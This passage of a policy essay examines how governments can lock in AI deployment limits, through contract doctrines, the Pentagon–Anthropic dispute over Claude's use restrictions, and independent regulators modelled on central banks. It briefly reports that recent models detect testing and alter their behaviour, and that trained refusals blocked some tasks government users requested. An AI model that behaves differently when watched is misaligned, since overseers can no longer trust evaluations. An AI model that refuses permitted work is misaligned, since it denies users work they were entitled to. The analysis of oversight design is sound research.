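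The other main exception covers contracts and property, and Marshall's court applied it in Fletcher v. Peck itself. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold a huge area of land after many of its members had taken bribes to approve the sale. The next legislature cancelled it. The court nevertheless protected later buyers who hadn't known about the bribes, partly because the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts". The clause doesn't apply to Congress, which is accountable for its broken promises under other rules.

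### Three American doctrines

If governments could make binding contracts about every future policy, a legislature could use them to bind its successors in ways it can't by statute. American courts have developed three doctrines to prevent this.

The reserved powers doctrine makes some state promises void from the start. In 1867 Mississippi granted a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years, but soon afterwards it adopted a constitution that banned lotteries. In Stone v. Mississippi (1880) the Supreme Court upheld the ban because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. Financial promises are more likely to hold. In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised bondholders that their joint port authority would limit its spending on loss-making passenger trains. Both states repealed the promise in 1974, and the Court struck down New Jersey's repeal in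 1977.

Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts assume that a government has kept its power to change the law unless it gave up that power in unmistakable terms. States enrolled their employees in Social Security, the federal pension system, under agreements that let the states withdraw on two years' notice. In 1983 Congress abolished that right. California's public agencies sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1986, because nothing in the agreements clearly limited Congress's power to change the law.

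The sovereign acts doctrine excuses the government from paying when a general law prevents it from performing a contract. After the First World War, the US Army sold silk to a buyer named Horowitz and promised to ship it promptly. Another part of the government then barred silk from rail freight, and the price fell before the goods arrived. The Supreme Court held in 1925 that the government, as a contractor, did not have to pay for the effects of a rule it had imposed on everyone as a lawmaker.

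A state that sold a developer a promise never to restrict its models would probably be in Mississippi's position. It is less clear whether a promise to the public or a rival developer to keep a restriction would bind the state, because the precedents mostly concern promises not to regulate. But a court could easily hold that the power to protect the public includes the power to decide that a safety rule is no longer needed. A promise to pay money if the policy changes is more likely to be enforceable.

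### United States v. Winstar

The Supreme Court examined such a promise in United States v. Winstar (1996). Around 1980, American savings banks were losing money because they had lent for decades at low fixed rates and now had to pay depositors much higher rates. Hundreds failed. The federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to pay all the depositors, so regulators asked healthier banks and outside investors to take over the failing ones.

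Few buyers would take on a bank whose debts exceeded its assets without something in return. In 1981, for example, Glendale Federal took over a Florida bank with a shortfall of about $734 million. Regulators offered an accounting promise instead of cash. A buyer could treat the shortfall as an asset called "supervisory goodwill", count it towards its legally required capital, and write it off over as long as 40 years. Regulators used this approach under fiscal pressure, because a promise about future rules cost the government nothing that year.

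In 1989 Congress passed a law that tightened capital requirements and sharply limited the use of goodwill to meet them. Many banks that had met the old requirements immediately fell short of the new ones. Regulators seized two of the three banks in the case, and the third, Glendale, survived by raising private money. The owners asked the courts for damages rather than asking them to suspend the new law.

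Seven of the nine justices agreed that the government owed them, but for different reasons. Justice David Souter's plurality opinion treated the contracts as a kind of insurance. Regulators could promise that the government would bear the loss if Congress changed the rules, even though they could not promise that Congress would leave the rules alone. Making the government pay would not block the new law, so Souter saw no need to apply the unmistakability doctrine. Justice Antonin Scalia and two others applied the doctrine and found that the contracts satisfied it, because a regulator's promise about regulatory treatment would otherwise have been worthless.

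The government also relied on the sovereign acts doctrine. Souter rejected that defence partly because the 1989 law had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own contracts. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, fearing that the decision would weaken long-standing protections for the government's power to legislate.

Winstar established that the banks had a claim but did not set the amount. A lower court awarded Glendale about $909 million in 1999, but an appeals court overturned that award. Glendale then won about $381 million, mainly to cover what it had spent in reliance on the promise. The appeals court upheld that amount in 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the law.

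A contract can therefore make a change of policy expensive without preventing it. The expense may also fail to deter the people who make the change. Few of the legislators serving in 1989 had to find the money in 2004, and the Treasury usually pays such judgments from a standing fund, so the agency responsible may not bear the cost. Winstar also might not help a company if Congress relaxed an AI limit for the whole industry. That change might count as a general act of the kind that defeated Horowitz's claim, unless the contract made clear that the government would pay even then.

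### The English rule against fettering discretion

English courts start from a stricter position. A public body that holds a power for the public good must remain free to use it, so a promise that restricts ("fetters") its future judgement may have no legal effect. During the First World War, British officials promised the owners of a Swedish ship, the Amphitrite, that the ship could leave port if it carried enough approved cargo. The owners complied, but the government detained the ship anyway. In 1921 the court refused them damages, holding that the government could not use a contract to limit its freedom in matters of national welfare. The owners might have received damages under the reasoning in Winstar.

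The rule doesn't release the government from ordinary commercial contracts, and public bodies must sometimes keep promises to individuals. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, could live in a particular care home for life. The court weighed the unfairness to her against the authority's reasons for closing the home, which were largely financial. Someone who relied on an explicit promise about AI testing might try the same argument, but courts are much more cautious when a promise affects the whole country. A British government that wanted to contract for a lasting limit would do better to ask Parliament for a statute expressly authorising the contract.

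### Stabilisation clauses

Foreign investors have long asked for stronger protection than national courts offer. A company that builds a mine or pipeline can't move it if the host government doubles its taxes. Many such companies insist on a stabilisation clause, which protects the project from later changes in the law. One type, the freezing clause, applies the law as it stood when the parties signed. Another, the economic equilibrium clause, lets the government change the law but requires it to compensate the company or adjust the contract to restore the expected profit.

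These clauses bind states more tightly than most domestic contracts do, because international arbitrators usually decide disputes and courts in most countries will enforce their awards against a state's commercial assets. But even arbitrators interpret the clauses narrowly. Kuwait took over the oil company Aminoil's concession in 1977 despite a stabilisation clause. In 1982 the tribunal decided that a state could give up its right to nationalise only explicitly and for a limited time, so it let the takeover stand and awarded Aminoil compensation.

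Critics mainly object that the clauses protect investors from laws that people need. In 2003 Amnesty International argued that contracts for an oil pipeline through Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey would discourage Turkey from enforcing human rights and environmental standards, because it might then have to pay compensation. The companies then made a binding promise not to use the contracts that way. Critics also object that governments often negotiate the clauses in secret, and that poor countries accept terms that rich ones would refuse.

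For AI, the usual clause would work against stricter limits. A developer offered a data centre site would want protection from stricter safety rules, and a government that agreed would make its deployment limits more expensive to tighten. A contract with a neighbouring state or an independent testing company could in principle protect a limit from being relaxed, but the other party could still agree to drop the clause.

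### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In the best-known dispute over contractual limits on AI, a private supplier wanted to restrain the government. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the original terms, which were looser than Anthropic's commercial ones. They permitted work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

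The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, at first saw no security risk in these limits. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Department's own AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put such a term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too or be barred from defence work as a "supply chain risk". He also suggested that the government could get Claude without the limits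 by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. It did not think Claude could conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it believed AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei told the Department that he was not second-guessing its military expertise, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

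The Department argued that soldiers and elected leaders, not a company, should choose among lawful military uses. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei had since confirmed that the company did not object. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, says a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system creates uncertainty in operations.

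This is a serious concern, since a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission. But the telephone call was part of Anthropic's offer to make exceptions, and commanders could plan around a fixed limit. Anthropic's concern about "lawful" is also serious. The government writes the law and the executive interprets much of it, so a contract that permits every lawful use adds no restraint beyond the law.

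On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

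### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the appeals judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than avoiding judicial interference with military AI during a war.

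Lin gave final judgment largely for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. The government's written justification was a four-page memo. The government's lawyers had conceded that Anthropic had no secret access to deployed models and that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, so their remaining argument was that the government could not trust the company. Lin concluded that the measures punished Anthropic for criticising the government, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

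On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even if done with good motives. It also accepted that the Department could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

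The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI limits for years without suffering for it. The Department acted only after the negotiations failed. That is good evidence that the contract mattered, but it doesn't fully answer Lin's question of why the Department went so much further when it could have stopped buying Claude.

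Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that contractors must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being legally deemed a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

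The judges also emphasised different facts about Claude. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its contractual limits on the defence version, see how the Department used it, or change a model after delivery. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models and that some had blocked tasks that government users requested. These findings are compatible, because a supplier with no control over a model it has delivered can still train the next one to behave differently. But the Department tests each new model before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why that testing would miss a problem.

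The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. In September the Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting the request and calling the designation a pretext (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.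 The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

Neither court enforced the limits on surveillance and weapons, and Anthropic did not ask them to. Lin agreed that the Department could choose any AI supplier. Even a complete victory would therefore let Anthropic compete for defence work again but would not restore any limits on what the Department does with other companies' models. In Winstar the government paid for changing its mind, but here the supplier has borne most of the known cost. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul (*Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), but no court has confirmed that figure. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. A smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts might not have been able to refuse the Department.

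### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July it published principles for its national security work, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes them. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions". The first two closely resemble the limits the Department would not accept from Anthropic, and the third goes beyond them.

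If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Department did not object to every limit on these subjects and may have cared more about who interprets them. A contractual ban on "autonomous weapons" restrains the Department much less if the Department, rather than the supplier, decides what counts as one. The Department's existing policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Department can revise that policy itself. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though his opinion is weak evidence because he was a competitor who had just lost the business. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to describe its terms as strict, and its summary leaves unclear who would decide a disputed case or what would follow a breach.

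### How much each kind of clause can do

The two lawsuits and the older cases suggest how well different clauses would protect a deployment limit. The table lists who can waive each clause and how the government might avoid the limit without a waiver.

| Clause | Who can waive it | How the government avoids it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Damages fixed in advance | The party to whom the government would owe the money | It pays |
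| Right for a named third party | That third party, once it has accepted or relied on the right | It pays damages, or passes a law that removes the right |
| Consent from several holders | All of them, or whatever majority the contract sets | It wins over enough holders, or pays damages |
| Notice period | Whoever is entitled to the notice | It gives notice early, or pays for the missing months |
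| Limit that the supplier enforces technically | The supplier | It changes supplier, or compels this one |

**Damages fixed in advance** would avoid a 15-year argument like Glendale's over how much a broken promise cost. But American courts enforce a fixed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and English courts reject one that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. In the earlier numerical example, a limit lasted five years only with a penalty of 295. A company that would lose 5 if the limit were relaxed probably couldn't collect that much.

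In the United States, federal officials generally can't promise money that Congress has not provided, so an agency can't bind the Treasury to a vast future payment on its own authority. Most federal contracts also include a clause that lets the government terminate for its own convenience, paying for work already done but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. Leaving the clause out may not help, because in 1963 a federal court read one into a contract that lacked it. Congress would probably have to authorise any effective penalty for relaxing an AI limit by statute.

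**Rights for third parties** address the risk that the developer will waive its claim because it, too, wants the limit relaxed. A 1999 English statute lets the parties to a contract give an outsider the right to enforce it. Once the outsider has accepted or relied on that right, the parties usually need its consent to remove it. American law has similar rules, but courts hesitate to let members of the public enforce government contracts, so the contract should name the third party and state its right explicitly. As in the earlier example, the best choice is a body that would lose heavily from a breach and can't easily sell its consent. The Anthropic contract had no such party. The Americans protected by its surveillance limit could not have enforced that limit, which depended on one company's willingness to lose the business.

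Requiring consent from several holders makes a waiver harder to obtain. Suppose five organisations hold the right, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing to relax a limit. The chance that all five agree is 17 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for at least four and 84 per cent for at least three, so a small change in the required majority matters a great deal. All five would be much more likely to agree if one developer funded them or the same political campaign persuaded them.

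Requiring everyone to agree can also block sensible changes. After Argentina defaulted on its bonds in 2001, holders of about 93 per cent of the debt exchanged it for new bonds worth less, but a few investors refused and sued. Argentina paid them billions of dollars in 2016. Many governments now issue bonds that let a large majority of holders change the terms for everyone. An AI contract could include a similar clause, so that one holder couldn't keep a useless test in place.

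**Notice periods** give people time to object before a relaxation takes effect. They add less delay than they seem to. In the earlier example without a penalty, the government wanted to relax the limit after 1.32 years. If it had to give a year's notice and foresaw this, it would do so after about four months and still relax the limit on time. A notice period works better against sudden temptations, such as a rival's product launch or an ultimatum in a negotiation. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept new terms, while the Department gave itself six months to replace Claude. A clause requiring equal notice from both sides would have left more time for a compromise, although Congress could still override it by statute.

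**Limits that the supplier enforces technically** don't depend on the buyer's honesty. A developer can train a model to refuse a task, add software that detects forbidden uses, or run the model only on its own servers. A purely contractual limit is weak when the supplier can't see how the customer uses the model, as with Claude on defence systems. Monitoring software in the defence version scored how risky each request looked, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't block anything.

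The D.C. Circuit's decision makes the stronger versions legally risky in American defence work. The majority thought Anthropic's ability to enforce contractual limits through training gave the Department reason to worry that a critical system might fail. The National Law Review's article points out that the same reasoning could apply to a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. A supplier could ask the government to promise not to treat agreed safeguards as a supply chain risk. Under the unmistakability doctrine, that promise would have to be worded very clearly, and a court might still refuse to enforce it in an emergency.

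Giving the technical controls to an independent outsider could reduce the Department's fear of a supplier's veto. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract that gives an outsider the authority to stop a frontier AI system, and says nobody should rely on a power to stop that has never been used or tested. In a military contract, the outsider could test the agreed restrictions before delivery and approve any later change, so that neither the supplier nor the Department could alter them alone. The Department would still have to trust the outsider not to interfere during an operation, so the contract might limit the outsider's role to the period before deployment.

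A government can also avoid one supplier's limit by buying from another. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Suppliers that agreed among themselves to insist on the same limit could face an antitrust suit, so a common limit would probably have to come from Congress. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

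## Giving the decision to an independent body

A contract can penalize a government for relaxing a limit, but ministers still decide whether to relax it. They could instead give that decision to someone less tempted to relax the limit. Many countries have done this with interest rates by making their central banks independent, and economists have studied the results for about forty years. Their work concerns inflation, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

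### Rogoff's central banker

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government remedy the inflation problem in Kydland and Prescott's model by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, and letting that person set monetary policy.

A simplified version of his model explains the benefit and the cost. Suppose output differs from its natural level by π − πᵉ + u, where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and u is a shock nobody foresaw, such as a jump in oil prices. The government would like output to be k above its natural level. It chooses π to minimise the loss

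π² + λ(π − πᵉ + u − k)²

where λ is the weight it gives to output compared with inflation. Once people have formed their expectations, the government's best choice is

π = λ(πᵉ + k − u)/(1 + λ).

People can work this out, and because shocks average zero, they expect inflation of λk. Output then differs from its natural level by only u/(1 + λ), so on average the government gets inflation of λk and no extra output.

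A banker with a smaller λ produces less inflation but does less to cushion the economy against shocks. The table uses invented numbers, with k = 2.

| Who decides | λ | Average inflation (%) | Fall in output after a shock of −3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A banker who dislikes inflation more | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Rogoff proved that the best choice is a banker who cares more about inflation than the government does but still cares about output. The government's own weight on output, λ, is already the best one for dealing with shocks, so a banker with a slightly smaller λ handles shocks almost as well and noticeably reduces inflation. When λ is already near zero, lowering it further noticeably worsens the response to shocks and brings almost no benefit from lower inflation.

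For a deployment limit, the equivalent of this banker is a regulator who weighs the harm from releasing a model more heavily than ministers do. The regulator should still care about the benefits, because one who cared only about harm would block a model that hospitals urgently needed in an epidemic.

Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to inflate will also be tempted to dismiss or overrule the central banker who stops it. Delegation therefore helps only if it is harder for the government to take the decision back than it would have been to make the decision itself.

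### Whether independence lowers inflation

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Average inflation was about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment didn't differ systematically with independence, so the lower inflation seemed to have no economic downside.

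A wider study by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) covered up to 72 countries. Central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor lost the job predicted inflation better, evidently because some governments ignored laws that promised the governor a long term.

Critics doubt that independence causes the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that independence and low inflation both come from a financial industry that dislikes inflation and has the political strength to defend a central bank that fights it. Bernd Hayo made a similar argument about the public, using surveys in which Germans were unusually worried about rising prices. If they are right, a country that copied Germany's law but lacked similar opposition to inflation among its voters or banks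 would see little reduction in inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained almost none of the difference in inflation between countries after controlling for other characteristics, such as openness to trade.

Sudden changes in one country provide better evidence than comparisons between countries. In May 1997, five days after winning an election, Britain's Labour government surprised investors by letting the Bank of England set interest rates. Within weeks, investors' expectations of long-term inflation, inferred from bond prices, fell by roughly half a percentage point. The British public can't have become much more averse to inflation in that time, so independence probably has some effect of its own, though a smaller one than the comparisons between countries suggest.

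### What carries over to AI

Time inconsistency affects deployment limits too, and governments can find people who worry about AI more than ministers do, but the rest of the analogy is weaker.

The main difference between a central bank and an AI regulator is that the regulator's performance is harder to measure. Britain's inflation target is 2 per cent, and statisticians publish the actual figure every month, so anyone can see whether the Bank is doing its job. There is no agreed level of acceptable risk from AI, and nobody can measure the risk directly. Suppose a careful regulator approves only models with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while a careless one approves models with a 3 per cent chance. After 20 releases, the careful regulator has an 82 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one 54 per cent, so a clean record would barely help the public tell them apart.

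An independent regulator may not be able to evaluate the models it oversees. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that oversight depends on this ability. Recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this. Central banks don't have this problem when they measure inflation, because recording prices doesn't change them.

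A central bank also controls its own instrument and can reverse a mistaken interest rate at its next meeting, whereas an AI regulator depends on developers for access to their models and can't recall published weights. If Posen is right about who protects central banks, an AI regulator lacks an equivalent protector, because the best-organised group with an interest in its decisions is the industry that wants its products released.

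### Six tests of independence

An official who can say no in theory may be unable to in practice. For an AI regulator, independence has six parts:

1. The minister who wants a model released doesn't choose the regulator's head alone, and the head's term outlasts the government's.
2. The government can dismiss the head only for a serious reason, which a court can review.
3. The budget doesn't depend each year on the goodwill of ministers or of the companies under review.
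4. The regulator has a legal right to test models and read internal records before release.
5. It can stop a release itself, instead of advising someone else to.
6. It must publish its findings by a deadline, even if the government or the developer objects.

These parts depend on each other. If a regulator can stop a release but a minister can fire its head, the minister effectively holds that power. A regulator that can't see the models has to guess when to use its power.

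The table applies the six tests to the public bodies that do most of this work in the United States, Britain and the EU.

| Test | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Commerce Department | Science department | European Commission |
| Dismissal | No special protection | Ordinary civil-service rules | Ordinary staff rules |
| Budget | $10 million a year | About eight times as much, through its department | Through the Commission |
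| Access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand documents and access |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but doesn't approve releases |
| Duty to publish | None | None, though it publishes research | No general duty to publish test results |

**The US centre** fails every test. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reports that the department also gave it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

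In November 2026 the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The article relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. According to the Associated Press, the centre had hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

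The move to the White House may have started earlier, in about April, when the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. This date comes from CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. By October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some outsiders think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, which may be true for a body that only gives advice. But an adviser who reports to the White House can't credibly tell the public that the White House has ignored a warning.

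In June, a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Enacting it would make the centre harder to close, but would not by itself make it independent.

The UK AI Security Institute has more money and has published more steadily, but it is part of a government department, and no statute defines its job. It tests unreleased models because developers let it. A minister could change its priorities, or a developer could refuse access, without breaking any law.

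**The EU AI Office** has the strongest powers because it acts for the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a provider that refuses. The Office is protected from national governments, which can't give the Commission orders, but not from the Commission itself, which proposed the 2026 delay to the act's high-risk duties. A commissioner who wanted to relax a limit on AI could overrule the Office without dismissing anyone.

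### The Supreme Court and the power to dismiss

Congress can no longer give an American regulator everything on the list, because it cannot protect the regulator's head from dismissal. The U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. A 1914 law had allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

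In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine justices sided with the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which since 1935 had let Congress protect members of independent commissions from being fired without cause. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it. An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress had relied on the old rule when it created these agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions without cause too.

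The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is the only exception so far. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court voted 5–4 to uphold the rule that the president can remove its governors only "for cause". The majority relied on the history of the country's first national banks, which had also been free from presidential control. Trump had tried to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that she was entitled to notice and a hearing first, and can stay in office while the case continues. The Court has not decided whether the allegation, if true, would be sufficient cause.

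Congress can't simply give AI decisions to the Federal Reserve. The law firm Jones Day (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's warning that Congress may not assign the Fed powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and approving AI models has little to do with monetary policy. Courts also have no founding-era example of an independent technology regulator to rely on.

Under American law, the president can therefore fire the head of any federal body that can block a release. The head of a body that only investigates and reports has a better chance of protection from removal, because the Court distinguished such work from executive power. Congress might place a testing body in the legislative branch, like the Congressional Budget Office. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head. States have more freedom because the ruling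 concerns the federal executive, but Congress could override their AI laws.

Congress can still control how a commission decides. The Congressional Research Service suggests supermajority rules, which on a commission balanced between the parties would require at least one vote from the minority. If the commission deadlocks, a model stays off the market if companies need approval before releasing it, but not if they can release anything the commission hasn't blocked. A president could dismiss members who refused to approve a release, but the Senate would normally have to confirm their replacements.

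MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November 2026 that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, developers could release the model anyway. This would protect them from an endless review, but an administration could allow a dangerous release by doing nothing. A safer compromise would let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

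### An outside supervisor and two approvals

Removal power matters less if the person who can say no isn't a government official. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a team of supervisors inside each frontier company. The companies would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, so no company would pay its own supervisors directly. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The team could stop training runs above a certain size, releases of models above a certain level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

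The model is bank supervision, in which officials can raise a question, then issue a warning and finally an order. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that bank supervisors also fail. The Swiss regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore want supervisors to record and review decisions not to act, as well as decisions to stop something.

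They also admit that a contract "will hold the willing" and nobody else. If an order to stop would waste years of work, a company could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work abroad. They suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of doing business, and that the power to stop work take effect only after an agreed number of companies have signed. They think lasting oversight needs a statute with licences and penalties. But a statute brings back the problem of who controls the regulator, at least in the United States. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea, which they disclose.

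Their paper only briefly proposes requiring two separate approvals, or "two keys", before anyone lets a system run faster than people can respond. The phrase comes from nuclear weapons, where two officers must turn keys too far apart for one person to reach both. Another of their examples, Sweden's constitution of 1809, is closer to a government binding itself. Under that constitution, a decision by the king was void unless a minister also signed it, and the minister was accountable for the decision.

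The government could relax a deployment limit only if an independent body also agreed. Suppose each would mistakenly approve 20 per cent of dangerous models and mistakenly refuse 10 per cent of safe ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent of dangerous models get both approvals, but the share of safe models refused rises from 10 to 19 per cent. The second approval adds little if both rely on the same report from the developer, because they will tend to make the same mistakes, or if one person can dismiss both approvers. A sensible rule would require both approvals to relax a limit but let either body impose an emergency stop, with a quick appeal for the developer.

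Congress can't simply give itself a veto over executive decisions to relax a limit. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a new law. Congress can get a similar result by writing the limit into a statute and giving no official the power to waive it, so that relaxing it would take a new act. The British Parliament has more options, and could require both a minister's decision and a vote in each house before a limit is relaxed.

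### Capture, mandate and abolition

An independent regulator may end up serving the industry it oversees, which economists call capture. The risk is high in AI because few people outside the companies understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for an AI company or hope to. The Commerce Department described the US centre in 2025 as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a role that could conflict with any duty to refuse companies' requests. Private evaluators are no more independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest on tests by the companies or by evaluators they choose. The White House Accord also leaves that choice to the companies. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Pooled funding and a waiting period before staff can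 join a developer would reduce the risk of capture, but the regulator would still depend as much on developers for information.

The objection about democracy is harder to answer. In Slaughter the majority argued that voters need to know whom to blame, and that agencies free of the president tend to become subservient to Congress instead. A partial answer, used in central banking, is for elected politicians to choose the goal and leave only the means to experts. In Britain the Treasury sets the inflation target. It can also overrule the Bank of England on interest rates in an emergency, but only through a public order that lapses unless Parliament approves it within 28 days.

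This division works less well for AI. A legislature can list the abilities that a regulator must test for, but it can't state an acceptable level of risk as precisely as it can state an inflation target. Deciding whether a model's benefits to millions of people justify the risk that it might help a few criminals is therefore a political judgement. Delegation is easier to justify for narrow questions, such as whether a developer has completed the required tests, than for the overall balance of risk and benefit.

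A legislature can also abolish the body or stop paying for it. In 1995 Congress ended the funding for its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science, and the office closed even though the law that created it was never repealed. Even the national banks that the Supreme Court used to justify the Federal Reserve's independence each lasted only twenty years, because the government didn't renew their charters. The European Central Bank is much safer, because its independence rests on a treaty that the member states can change only unanimously. The EU AI Office has no such protection, because the Commission set it up by its own decision.

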